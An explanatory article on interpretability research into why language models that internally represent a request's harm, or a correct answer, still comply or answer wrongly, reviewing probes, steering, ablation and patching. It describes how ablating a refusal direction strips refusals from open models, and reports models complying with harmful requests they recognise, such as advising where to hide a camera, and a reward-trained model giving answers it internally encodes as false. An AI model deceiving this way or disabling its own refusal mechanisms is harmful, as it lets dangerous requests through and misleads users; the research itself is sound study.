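# When language models represent a danger internally but do not act on it: readout and routing failures

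## What does it mean for a model to represent a danger and not act on it?

A large language model computes its answers from activations, the lists of numbers it produces while processing a text. When a model's weights are public, researchers can record these numbers and test what information they contain. In several models, the activations distinguish dangerous requests from safe ones, or answerable questions from unanswerable ones, much better than the answers do. A model has a representation-action gap when a simple classifier can predict some property from its activations but its output does not reflect that property.

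In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied harmful requests that Llama2-chat-7B, an open-weight chat model, had answered instead of refusing. They recorded the model's activations at the end of each request and compared them with the average activations for 100 harmful requests and for 100 harmless ones. In 93.9% of cases the activations were closer to the harmful average, even though the model had complied. That figure does not hold across models, since the share was only 59.3% in Llama3-instruct-8B and 54.6% in Qwen2-instruct-7B.

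Researchers can also observe the gap without access to activations. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) tests assistants that process both images and text, and asks them follow-up questions about the harm in each request. When asked to help secretly record another person, Gemini identified the intent, the target and the loss of privacy, but still suggested where to hide the camera. Overall, the assistants refused 50.2% of the requests whose harm they could identify and 24.4% of the rest. Results like these show that a gap exists, but researchers have to look inside the model to find out where it arises.

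### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a vector of a few thousand numbers (4,096 in Qwen3-8B). A chat model also wraps the user's text in a template of marker tokens. Much of the research on refusal takes its measurements at the markers between the request and the reply.

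The vectors then pass through a stack of a few dozen layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer changes it by addition:

*x*′ = *x* + attention(*x*), then *x*″ = *x*′ + MLP(*x*′)

The attention block moves information between positions. Each of its heads computes which earlier tokens are relevant to the current one and copies information from them. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block applies a nonlinear transformation to the residual stream at each position separately. Researchers say that a component "reads from" the residual stream when it takes the stream as input, and "writes to" it when it adds its output to the stream.

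After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next. A refusal usually begins with a stock phrase such as "I cannot", so the logits at the first position of the reply largely determine whether the model refuses.

A direction is a vector of length 1 in the space of activations, and an activation's value along it is their dot product, a single number. Many properties of a text seem to correspond to directions, so harmful requests, for example, have higher values along one direction than harmless requests do. Cosine similarity compares two directions and is 1 when they are the same and 0 when they are perpendicular. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.1 is small but too large to be pure chance.

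A linear probe is a classifier that learns one direction and a threshold from labelled activations. Its usual score is the AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A property is decodable if a probe can predict it on examples it did not train on.

Decodability leaves open whether the model itself makes any use of the property. To find out, researchers intervene while the model runs.

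- Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations. If the answer changes, something downstream responds to that direction, at least at the strength of the push.
- Ablation removes something, either the activations' component along a direction or the output of a head or MLP block. If the behaviour changes, it depended on the missing part; if it survives, the model may simply have had a substitute.
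- Activation patching, or interchange, runs the model on two inputs and copies an activation from one run into the other. The inserted value comes from a real run, so patching usually stays closer to states the model can reach than a large steering push does.

### The refusal direction

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) is the reference point for this field. The study covered 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, the researchers averaged the activations over 128 harmful instructions and over 128 harmless ones, at the template tokens after the request, and took the difference between the two averages. Ablating a direction found this way made the models refuse far fewer of 100 harmful test requests. Adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, when Gemma 7B was asked for three health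 benefits of yoga, it replied that the information could be dangerous.

The "refusal direction" could reflect the harm in a request, the coming refusal or a mixture of both. The researchers derived it from the difference between the models' average activations on harmful and harmless requests, and the models refused nearly all the harmful requests and almost none of the harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues later separated harmfulness from refusal by measuring at different tokens, and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between a harmfulness direction and a refusal direction in Llama2.

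The claim that a single direction mediates refusal also needs qualifying. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) derives a direction for each of 11 sets of refusals and finds that the directions are geometrically distinct, although steering along any of them produces much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, cites work by Wollschläger and colleagues in which cones of directions can each mediate refusal. One direction is enough to control refusal in the models that Arditi and colleagues tested, but that doesn't mean refusal consists of only one direction.

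### From input to action

Four steps lead from a harmful request to a refusal. First, the model's activations must encode the harm. Second, a later component must read that encoding, meaning that its output changes when the harm signal changes. Third, this influence must reach the position and layer where the choice between answering and refusing forms, and be strong enough to outweigh whatever favours answering. Fourth, the model must carry out the choice in the tokens it generates. A probe tests only the first step, and researchers have found failures at each of the other three.

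*Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes an unusually clear readout failure. In some of its very small models, the right answer could be decoded almost perfectly throughout training, yet the finished model took its answer from the wrong slot of the input on up to 87% of the cases that could reveal the error.

Refusal can also draw on only part of what the model represents. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) patched activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B, restricting the patch to a set of moral directions and then widening that set. The effect on the model's moral judgments grew to 66% of the effect of an unrestricted patch, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about a quarter, roughly what a single harm direction transferred. The sample is small, and the confidence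 interval on the difference between the two effects includes zero.

A signal can also disappear on its way to the output. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reports that the residual stream of smaller models holds the correct count of a repeated word until an MLP block overwrites it. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a handover from attention to MLP blocks in refusal. Across 18 pairs of models before and after instruction training, early attention blocks contributed most to separating harmful from harmless requests. In the trained models, late MLP blocks added most of the support for refusal. Disturbing the attention blocks shifted refusal, but resetting the later MLP outputs to their original values removed much of that shift.

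A signal may also reach the model's output intact but fail to determine its answer. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) examines models that must judge whether an item is valid. The gap between the logits for "yes" and "no" ranked valid items above invalid ones with a score of 0.887. But the whole range of values lay far on the "yes" side, 4.6 standard deviations from the decision threshold, so the model always said yes. Fitting a single threshold to this gap brought performance to 81%, with no need for a probe.

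A model can fail to act on its own conclusion. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) cites a study in which a model worked out the best-scoring option in its written reasoning and then chose a different one.

These steps are a bookkeeping device. In a real network they overlap, and one layer may do part of several.

### Readout failure and routing failure

In a readout failure, the property is decodable, but no later component that affects the decision responds to it enough to change the output. Researchers can test for this by steering at natural strength. They measure how far apart harmful and harmless requests lie along the feature's direction, then shift a harmless request's activations by that distance toward the harmful side. If the answer doesn't change, and a control shows that the set-up can change answers, the result suggests a readout failure.

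In a routing failure later components can respond to the property, but in the given context something suppresses its influence or fails to pass it on before the model's choice is fixed. Here the test needs a comparison. Either the feature controls behaviour in one context and not in another, or it gains control once the researcher changes a component downstream. (Expert routing, the selection of sub-networks in a mixture-of-experts model, is a separate matter despite the shared word.)

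*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports results that fit the pattern of a readout failure. A probe could predict from the agents' activations how decisively they favoured an action, but editing that representation did not reliably steer what they did. Frank (2026) describes a smaller example in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*. A direction for gender stereotypes was easy to extract from one model, but ablating it did not change the model's behaviour. The experiment used only eight stereotyped and eight neutral prompts, so the result is only suggestive.

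*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence of a routing failure. The researchers compared open-ended and multiple-choice versions of the same questions from a benchmark of hazardous knowledge. Llama-3.1-8B refused a substantial share of the open-ended versions and almost none of the multiple-choice versions. They then switched off the ten attention heads that contributed most to the choice of an answer letter. On questions that the model usually refused in open-ended form, the probability of a token that opens a refusal rose from under 1% to about 5%. It barely changed when they switched off random heads from the same layers. Refusal therefore depends on both the context and a downstream component, though the recovery was slight, and weaker still in Qwen3-8B. The internal signal they tracked was the refusal direction, so a stricter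 demonstration would also show that harmfulness remains decodable in the multiple-choice format.

Steering along a probe's direction may have no effect because that direction only correlates with the property, while the model relies on another one. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) considers this objection to its claim of a gap between belief and action, and replies that the model would still be failing to use an accurate and accessible estimate. That reply is fair, but it covers only one estimate. Another representation of the same danger could still influence the output, so a readout failure should be understood as specific to a particular direction.

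A diagnosis of readout failure is provisional. Steering that has no effect in one context is consistent with either a readout failure or a routing failure, and testing another context or component could show that an apparent readout failure is a routing failure.

### A two-direction example

A small calculation shows how a probe can detect harmful requests almost perfectly while the model still complies with them. Suppose harmful requests carry a signal of size 10 along a unit direction *u* and harmless requests carry none. Every activation also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The model refuses exactly when the activation's value along a second unit direction, *w*, exceeds 3.

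A probe along *u* can easily separate the two groups because they lie ten standard deviations apart. But the decision depends on the part of the signal along *w*, which is 10 times the cosine of the angle between *u* and *w*.

| Angle between *u* and *w* | Harm signal along *w* | Harmful requests refused | AUROC along *u* | AUROC along *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85° | 0.87 | 2% | about 1 | 0.73 |
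| 72.5° | 3.0 | 50% | about 1 | 0.98 |
| 66° | 4.07 | 86% | about 1 | 0.998 |

At 85 degrees the model complies with nearly every request, and at 66 degrees it refuses most harmful ones, although the probe's score is the same at both angles. Lowering the threshold works poorly at 85 degrees because so little of the signal reaches *w*. With a threshold of 0.5, the model would refuse 64% of harmful requests but also 31% of harmless ones.

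The example also shows why the steering test specifies natural strength. When *u* and *w* are 85 degrees apart, a push of 10 along *u* raises a harmless request's value along *w* by 0.87, and the answer almost never changes. A push of 35 raises it by 3.05, and the model refuses about half the time. An experimenter who tried only the larger push would conclude that the harm signal controls refusal, but that is true only at a strength that no request in this example reaches.

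The model has a routing failure if the angle stays at 66 degrees but an added component subtracts 3 along *w* whenever a request arrives in a certain format. A harmful request in that format reaches only 1.07 along *w*, and the model refuses fewer than 3% of them. It still refuses 86% of harmful requests in the ordinary format. Switching off the added component restores the refusals.

The sizes and the threshold are invented, but the angles were measured. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no valid answer, such as the cotangent of −540 degrees. Across 11 models, the direction that marks a question as impossible had a mean cosine of 0.087, or about 85 degrees, with the safety-refusal direction. In a smaller set of comparisons, it had a mean cosine of 0.40, or about 66 degrees, with a direction that separates replies acknowledging the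 problem from replies that answer anyway.

A wide angle in a real model does not by itself establish a readout failure. The example has one linear step, but a transformer has many nonlinear ones, and an MLP block can respond to a signal along *u* and write its output along *w* whatever the angle between them. Zhao and colleagues found low similarity between harmfulness and refusal directions, yet adding the harmfulness direction at the ninth layer of Llama3 made the model refuse 94% of harmless instructions. Angles can suggest where to look for a readout failure, but confirming one requires intervening on the model.

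### Names in the literature

Researchers do not use these terms uniformly. *Interpretability without actionability*, the title of a 2026 paper on clinical hazards, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026),

 is one label for the problem, and the term in the body of that paper is "knowledge-action gap". It denotes a measured distance: a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B separated hazardous from benign clinical cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, while the model's written answers caught 45.1% of the hazards. The term does not specify where the path breaks. "Belief-action gap" plays the same role in work on agents and games.

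"Routing failure" has the most varied meanings of these terms. In the work on counting, it includes cases where an MLP block overwrites a correct value, which fits the definition above. Frank uses "routing" for the learned link between a detected concept and a policy for answering, and infers this link when an intervention changes behaviour but leaves detection intact. Yi-1.5-9B lacks routing in Frank's sense, because its activations distinguish politically sensitive questions but it never refused one in English. Answering a factual question about politics is arguably not a failure, but otherwise the model would be a candidate for a readout failure by the tests above.

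Du and Hu contrast "routing failure" with "encoding failure", and their title adds "recognition-refusal misalignment" for a signal that is present but points away from the refusal direction. Whether their steering data show a readout failure depends on how the term is defined. When they steered Mistral-7B along the impossibility direction on answerable coding questions, the share of replies that switched to treating the question as invalid was 2.1% at each of the two lowest strengths, 12.5% at the next and 35.4% at the highest. Later components can evidently respond to the direction, but if the signal's natural size corresponds to the lower strengths, the same results count as a readout failure.

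## How can one tell that a model uses a feature and not only contains it?

Anyone who diagnoses a readout or routing failure claims both that the model contains a signal and that the signal does not control the answer. Either claim can be wrong. A probe may succeed because of how the researcher assembled the prompts, and an intervention may fail because it targeted the wrong direction. The kinds of evidence below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. Frank's study of political censorship includes most of them, and its conclusions look less secure at some steps than at others.

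### Fitting the training data

Frank probed nine open-weight models from five laboratories with 48 prompts. Half concerned subjects that are politically sensitive for the Chinese Communist Party, such as Tiananmen, Tibet and Xinjiang, and half were matched questions about other subjects. A linear classifier trained to separate the two groups from the activations at the last token classified every training prompt correctly, in every model and at every layer tested.

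The method's 100% score on political sensitivity does not by itself show that the models have a dedicated representation of it, because the method also scored 100% on food versus technology, science versus history, and geography versus music. In Qwen3-8B, it still scored 100% from layer 3 onward after Frank shuffled the labels at random, which left no real distinction to learn.

The explanation is a matter of counting. A linear classifier on Qwen3-8B's activations has 4,096 adjustable weights, one per dimension, and 48 prompts put only 48 conditions on them:

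*w* · *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for *i* = 1, …, 48

Here *x*ᵢ is the activation for prompt *i*, *y*ᵢ is its label (+1 or −1) and *w* is the vector of weights. Unless one prompt's activation is an exact weighted sum of the others, some *w* solves these equations for each of the 2⁴⁸ ways to label 48 prompts. In a plane, by comparison, a straight line can divide three points in every possible way if they don't lie on one line, but it can't do that for four. Frank's classifier had a small penalty on large weights, which rules out an exact solution but rarely puts a training prompt on the wrong side when the activations are well spread. Perfect training accuracy in this setting shows only that the prompts produce different activations.

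In 2019, Hewitt and Liang proposed control tasks, in which a second probe of the same design learns arbitrary labels. The researcher subtracts its score from the first probe's score on the real task. The difference, called selectivity, indicates how much of the result comes from the representation rather than the probe's own capacity. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) also cites a later method by Voita and Titov, which measures how much the representation helps a probe instead of whether a probe can fit the labels at all.

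*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) used a control task that prevented six false positives. A small neural network learned to predict the colour of an object from a language model's activations. On objects it had not seen, the right colour was among its top ten guesses 82% to 88% of the time, depending on the model. A control network trained on shuffled colours scored 88% to 99%. There are few common colour words, so ten guesses cover most of them without any information about the object.

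### Held-out examples and held-out categories

Frank split the 48 prompts into six parts and tested the classifier on each part after training it on the other five, so memorising the training prompts would not help. Accuracy was 73% to 100% across eight models and fell to about 50% when the labels were shuffled. The activations therefore carry information that separates political questions from the rest.

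A probe that predicts a model's behavior may be detecting properties of the input rather than an internal decision. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) studies agents that must either act on a request or ask for clarification. Probes predicted which they would do with an AUROC close to 1, but a classifier that used only word counts and a few facts about each request reached 0.93 to 0.99 on Qwen models. The probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of an internal decision, since the request alone was nearly enough to predict the behavior. The title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) describes another version of this problem.

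A probe can also succeed just by recognising a question if near-copies of it appear in both the training and test sets. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) guards against this by holding out one question at a time, together with every episode based on it. It also shuffles labels only among episodes of the same question, so the shuffled baseline keeps any information about the labels that comes from the question alone. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* takes the same precaution with its confidence intervals by resampling whole logical structures instead of single trials.

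Chance AUROC isn't always 0.5 in practice. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.68 for a probe on problems with invented direction words, against 0.615 for shuffled labels. The signal would look almost three times as large if it were measured from 0.5 instead of 0.615.

Holding out whole categories is a stricter test. Frank trained on five of the six political topics and tested on the sixth, and average accuracy ranged from 93.8% to 100% across eight models. This supports the view that the signal is more general than the vocabulary of one topic. The 50% for shuffled labels comes from the easier six-part test, so it is not directly comparable to these results.

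The test sets were very small, however. The category sizes in the paper add up to only 24 prompts, though the reported accuracies fit categories twice that size. If the categories were that large, Qwen3-8B's 97.9% corresponds to one misclassified prompt. Frank also picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results. Averaged over a fixed band of middle and late layers, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 78.8% in GLM-4 and from 99.0% to 83.3% in Phi-4, while the other six models stayed within six points. All six political topics involve China, so a direction that marks questions about China might pass the test as well as one that marks political sensitivity.

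A probe that generalises across topics may still fail on harder inputs. In *Competence-Based Evaluation*, a probe decoded the correct answer to a rephrased logic problem from Qwen3.5-9B with an AUROC of 0.98 at problem size 16, 0.75 at size 64 and 0.54 at size 256. A gap between what the probe decodes and what the model answers on short problems is therefore weak evidence about the model's errors on long ones. The answer may still be present at size 256, in a form that only a nonlinear probe might find.

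Even a sound probe can mislead if the researcher compares it only with the model's final answer. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* gives an example. Let the correct label *Z* be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the model's scores for the two answers be 0 and *Z* − 2. The second score is always negative, so the model always answers 0. A probe on the activations is right whenever the model errs, but the second score also determines *Z* exactly, so no information was lost before the output. To show such a loss, a researcher needs a probe that beats a classifier that reads the model's answer scores.

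### Ablation

Elazar and colleagues proposed amnesic probing in 2021. In this method, the researcher removes a property from a model's representations and checks whether the model's predictions change. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) cites it alongside work by Ravichander and colleagues, who showed that probes can score highly on properties that a model doesn't need for its task.

Frank applied a form of ablation to four models. The political direction was the difference between the average activations for the political and control prompts, and the intervention changed each activation *h* as follows:

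*h*′ = *h* − α(*h* · *v*)*v*

Here *v* is the political direction, scaled to length 1, and α sets the strength. Setting α = 1 removes the component along *v*, but the Qwen3-8B experiments used values from 2 to 20. At α = 2 the formula reverses the component, and at α = 8 it reverses it and makes it seven times as large. Using these values is closer to steering hard away from the political direction than to removing it.

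| Response | Other three models, unmodified | Other three models, after ablation | Qwen3-8B, after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 47% | 53% | 1% |
| Partly factual | 16% | 22% | 0% |
| Wrong event | 0% | 0% | 39% |
| Evasive | 19% | 13% | 1% |

Frank concludes that GLM-4, DeepSeek-R1-7B and Phi-4-mini gave accurate answers once the direction was removed. The table only weakly supports this. In the pooled conditions, accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 to 17 of 32, so nearly half were already accurate before the intervention.

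Qwen3-8B began to make things up, describing Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen and replacing the Hundred Flowers campaign with Waterloo. Frank reports a confabulation rate of 72%, but only 39% of the responses gave wrong events and 20% gave wrong dates. The total comes close to 72% only if it includes the 14% that were generic filler.

Frank's explanation is that the political direction in Qwen3-8B also carries facts about the events. Alternatively, the intervention may have damaged recall in general by pushing activations far outside their normal range. Ablating a safety direction in the same model produced no wrong events, which favours Frank's explanation if the two interventions were of similar size.

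The controls have the same limitation. Ablating directions for sentiment or formality, or a random direction, changed refusal rates by at most 8.3 percentage points in any of five models. But an activation usually has only a small component along a random direction, so multiplying that component by the same α changes the activation much less. Frank also repeated the Qwen3-8B test with separate prompts for choosing α and for measuring its effect. The model refused none of the measurement prompts before the intervention, so the replication could not show that ablation removes refusals.

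If ablating one direction has no effect, the model may have a substitute. Removing more dimensions can test for this, but the effect may not be selective. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) describes a direction in the multimodal model BAGEL that a probe could read but that gave no control over spatial reasoning. Removing 16 dimensions did not produce a selective effect either, which the paper interprets as a sign that the spatial information is entangled with the model's general abilities. In another model, Chameleon-7B, intervening on a single direction was enough.

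### Steering

Steering results apply only to the direction and strength that the researcher tested. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, compared reading and steering throughout the training of Pythia language models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 1,000 training steps, a probe could read the target variable with an AUROC of at least 0.990. Steering along the probe's direction had no meaningful effect in 43 of 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. The one clear positive result had a *z*-score of 2.49, which is not surprising among 48 tests. Xun concludes that the models increasingly ignore the variable as they represent it more strongly, but the experiment supports that conclusion only for the probe's direction.

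In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a probe perfectly identified the true answer while a reward-trained version of Gemma-9B kept giving the false one. Steering along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful, even when the added vector was 1.35 times the typical length of the residual stream vector. This is strong evidence against a simple causal role for that direction at the layers tested.

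The same work points out that a positive result would have been ambiguous, because every trial received the same push. Suppose "yes" is correct half the time and the push makes the model say "yes" more often. The push would correct some answers and spoil others, and an experimenter who looked only at the corrected ones would mistake a bias toward "yes" for evidence that the model uses its representation of truth. A better test pushes toward "yes" when "yes" is correct and toward "no" when it isn't, then reverses both pushes and checks whether the answers change with them.

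In *Competence-Based Evaluation*, Qwen3.5-9B said "yes" almost every time on short logical validity problems, although a probe could recover the correct answers with an AUROC of 0.92 to 1.00. Bertolazzi and colleagues (2026) found that steering toward plausibility changes a model's judgments of validity, and that steering toward validity changes its judgments of plausibility. Models in which the two directions were more alike also tended to confuse the concepts more. A direction can therefore influence behaviour and still mix two concepts, so successful steering doesn't confirm that the direction represents only the concept it is named after. Muthya Sudheendra and Srivastava's *When Decodability Is Not Enough* (2026), cited in *Decodability Is Not Validity* (2026), tests representation, behaviour and causation separately for logical validity.

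### Patching and the patching illusion

If a researcher patches the activation from a harmful request into a harmless one and the model refuses, something in that activation is enough to cause refusal in the new context. Apart from the harm, the two requests should be as similar as possible, because the patch may also carry over differences in topic or phrasing.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes several ways patching can fail. The inserted activation may not fit its new context, other circuits may do the same job, or the behaviour may depend on many activations at once. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026) reports a small case of the first problem in a two-layer model. Across 64 pairs of inputs, the model's prediction followed the patched activations 73.4% of the time and the surrounding tokens 25.0% of the time. In the one remaining pair, it matched neither input, which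 suggests that the patch created a state that neither input produces.

In 2023, Makelov and colleagues described a less obvious problem, now known as the patching illusion. Patching along a single direction can change a model's behaviour by activating a dormant pathway, a part of the network that can affect the output but stays inactive on ordinary inputs.

An invented example with two numbers shows how this works. Let an activation be (*a*, *b*), where *a* is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones. Nothing downstream reads *a*. The model refuses whenever *b* is above 0.5, but *b* is 0 for every real request, so it never refuses. A researcher now patches along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2. The harmful activation (1, 0) has the value 1/√2 along *v*, and the harmless activation (−1, 0) has the value −1/√2. To give the harmless activation the harmful value, the patch adds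 √2 times *v*:

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The model refuses because *b* is now 1. The patch used the difference in *a* to switch on *b*, so the refusal does not show that the harm signal controls refusal. Copying the whole activation would give (1, 0) and leave the answer unchanged. A patch along one direction is therefore suspicious if it has a larger effect than a patch of the full activation. This error is serious in research on the representation-action gap because it would make a readout failure look like a working connection.

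### Changes in what the model writes

Many intervention experiments measure a stand-in for behaviour, such as the probability of a refusal word or the choice between options A and B, which can misrepresent the effect on open-ended answers. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) compared the two kinds of measure for published steering directions. The refusal direction had a large effect on the multiple-choice questions but did not increase refusal in written answers (the average change was −0.13, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18). The direction for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, produced no gain on the original multiple-choice measure but clearly increased sycophancy in written answers.

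The generated text is the most direct evidence about behaviour, but small technical changes can alter it. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* reports that two software implementations of the same models often produced different continuations, even with random sampling switched off. The researchers therefore ran both arms of every causal comparison on the same implementation.

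The result also depends on which behaviour the researcher counts. Frank asked several generations of Alibaba's Qwen models 16 politically sensitive questions in Chinese. Qwen2.5-7B refused one, Qwen3-8B refused four and the two Qwen3.5 models refused none. But the average slant toward the party's position rose from 4.33 to 4.83 and then to 5.00 on a five-point scale. On comparable questions about Western events, the scores were close to 1. A researcher who counted only refusals would have concluded that the newest models were the least censored.

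The finding is important, but the evidence is thin. Qwen3.5 refused only four fewer questions than Qwen3, and two of Qwen3.5-9B's answers were short censorship scripts that the judge also tagged as resembling refusals. The judge was another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and no one had checked its top slant scores against human ratings. On a related task, Gemini classified 43 of 96 responses as politically evasive, and the human rater agreed on only 14 of them.

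Frank acknowledges that results from small samples can be unstable. A first screen of 46 models with eight prompts per condition suggested that many treated questions about China differently from matched questions about the West. With 32 prompts, the difference fell from 88 percentage points to 9 for Kimi-K2 and from 75 to −3 for one DeepSeek model.

### Control without a readable signal

The evidence so far concerns signals that a probe can read but that may not affect behaviour, but some signals affect behaviour even though a readout method misses them. Nadaf studied this with function vectors, which capture a task instead of an answer. A function vector is the average activation on prompts that include solved examples, such as countries and their capitals, minus the average on prompts without examples. Adding it to the model's activations on a new prompt can make the model perform the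 task. Nadaf compared this steering with the logit lens, which applies the model's final conversion into token scores to an earlier layer and checks whether the right answer is already among the top candidates.

Steering and the logit lens both succeeded in 58 of 72 combinations of task and model. In ten, steering worked but the lens could not find the answer at any layer. The lens found the answer but steering failed in only three. The most extreme case in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B involved capitals, where steering reached 88% accuracy and the lens found the answer at most 5.6% of the time. Small neural networks recovered the answer in five of the ten cases where only steering had worked, and no method Nadaf tried recovered it in the other five.

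This result is less surprising given that the two methods test for different things. A function vector resembles the instruction "name the capital", while the lens checks for the word "Paris". The scoring rules also differ, since steering succeeds if the right word appears anywhere in up to five generated tokens, but the lens has to find it as the next token. That may explain why capitals remained almost unreadable in Llama even when steering worked, because at the last layer the lens reads the model's own next-token scores. One of the ten cases is also doubtful, because its reported steering accuracy of 8.5% is below the study's threshold of 10%.

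Nadaf tested simple word tasks, and the steering vectors came from solved examples, not from a probe's direction. The three cases in which the answer was readable but steering failed therefore do not show that representation-action gaps are rare.

Sion had Gemma-4-31B pick the better of two routes through a small network of states. The model was right on all 60 easier problems and 48 of 60 harder ones. Sion then tested whether a probe could identify a state on the rejected route, information that a model might be expected to have when it chooses correctly. Across 293 pairs of problem versions, the probe was right on both versions in 2.0%, close to the 2.8% expected from guessing. Predictions from simple text features and the model's choice were right on both in 19.5%. The choice itself could be decoded with 97% to 100% accuracy, so the failure concerned only the rejected route.

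The failure turned out to reflect the probe more than the model, since the same probe could not reliably identify states that appeared in plain text in the prompt. An improved version did much better, reaching about 69% on pairs. But only two states were possible at that point, so a probe that recognised the chosen one could get the other by elimination, and a control that did exactly this scored 82%.

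Sion then redesigned the problems to block elimination and added a control test, which required the probe to identify a state on the chosen route with at least 80% accuracy. The probe scored 40% at the first attempt, so its failure on the rejected route was uninformative. With more training data and a different layer, it scored 89% on the control, but its accuracy on the rejected route was 52%, not clearly better than a coin toss. That result is informative about this probe and these problems, but it doesn't show that the model has no representation of the rejected route.

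Results can also differ between methods that all pass their controls. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) examines wrong answers for which the right answer remains readable inside the model. The logit lens could read the right answer in 23% to 42% of errors, and a trained probe could in 27% to 31%. A probe with randomised labels still flagged 10% to 15% of errors. The logit lens and a tuned version of it often disagreed about which errors to flag. Both flagged only 36% to 59% of the errors that at least one of them flagged. A claim that the model knew the answer therefore depends partly on the tool, especially when the claim is about a single response.

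### Checks for a claimed gap

- The probe works on categories it has not seen, and beats both shuffled labels and a classifier that sees only the text.
- The researchers compare the probe with the model's answer scores as well as its final answer.
- They choose the layer, threshold and steering strength on different prompts from the ones they report.
- They steer at the signal's natural strength, and their control directions produce a push of the same size.
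- When an intervention has no effect, another intervention at the same place does change the answer, which shows that the set-up works.
- A failed intervention on one direction leads to a test of several directions or of the whole activation.
- The measured behaviour is what the model writes, with categories for evasive, slanted and false answers as well as refusals, and people check a sample of any automated ratings.
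- The effect survives a larger set of prompts and appears in more than one model.

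## When do models recognise a harmful request and still comply?

To tell harm apart from refusal, Zhao and colleagues collected harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless requests that it had refused. The harmful requests came mainly from Sorry-Bench, a benchmark with 44 categories of unsafe request. The harmless ones came from XSTest, a set of innocent questions that contain alarming words. Llama3, for example, refused to explain the easiest way to sever employment with a company.

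### Two positions in the prompt

The researchers recorded activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply. Both positions can attend to the whole request, but only the second can also attend to the template tokens that follow it. Removing those template tokens lowered the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 100% to 85.3% in Llama2, from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama3.

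At each position and layer, the researchers averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused (*m*₁) and for harmless requests that it answered (*m*₀). They then scored the activation *h* of each exception by comparing it with the two averages:

*s*(*h*) = cos(*h*, *m*₁) − cos(*h*, *m*₀)

A positive score means that the activation is closer to those of harmful requests that the model refused. At the end of the request, the scores reflected whether the request was harmful. They were positive on average for harmful requests that the model answered and negative for harmless requests that it refused. At the end of the template, the signs reversed, and the scores reflected whether the model refused. Of the request's last token and the neighbouring tokens tested, only the last token gave scores that matched harmfulness for both these groups in all three models.

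These are averages, and in Qwen2 nearly half of the harmful requests that the model answered were closer to the harmless average. By this measure, the model failed to recognise those requests as harmful, so they are not representation-action gaps. A request with a positive score could also fall only just on the harmful side, and the model could answer it because its harm signal is weaker than in the requests it refuses.

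### A steering test that separates harm from refusal

Subtracting *m*₀ from *m*₁ at the end of the request gives the harmfulness direction. The refusal direction is the same kind of difference, taken between refused and accepted requests at the end of the template. In Llama2, the cosine between the two directions is about 0.1. This is low compared with the average cosine of 0.57 between the refusal direction and held-out requests that the model refused. Held-out requests that it accepted averaged −0.14. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar separation in a multilingual mixture-of-experts model.

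Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse harmless requests. In Llama3, both did so nearly every time at their best layers, but in Llama2 and Qwen2 the harmfulness direction was much less effective than the refusal direction. These results don't show what each direction represents, because a model could refuse either because it now treats the request as harmful or because the added direction makes the words of a refusal more likely.

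To distinguish these explanations, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. A push that makes the request seem more harmful should produce "Certainly", while a push towards refusing should produce "No". The results for Qwen2 were as follows.

| Request | Correct answer | Direction added | Effect on the answer |
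|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | No | Harmfulness | Shifts towards "Certainly" |
| Harmless | No | Refusal | Mostly stays "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Harmfulness, reversed | Shifts towards "No" |
| Harmful | Certainly | Refusal, reversed | Mostly stays "Certainly" |

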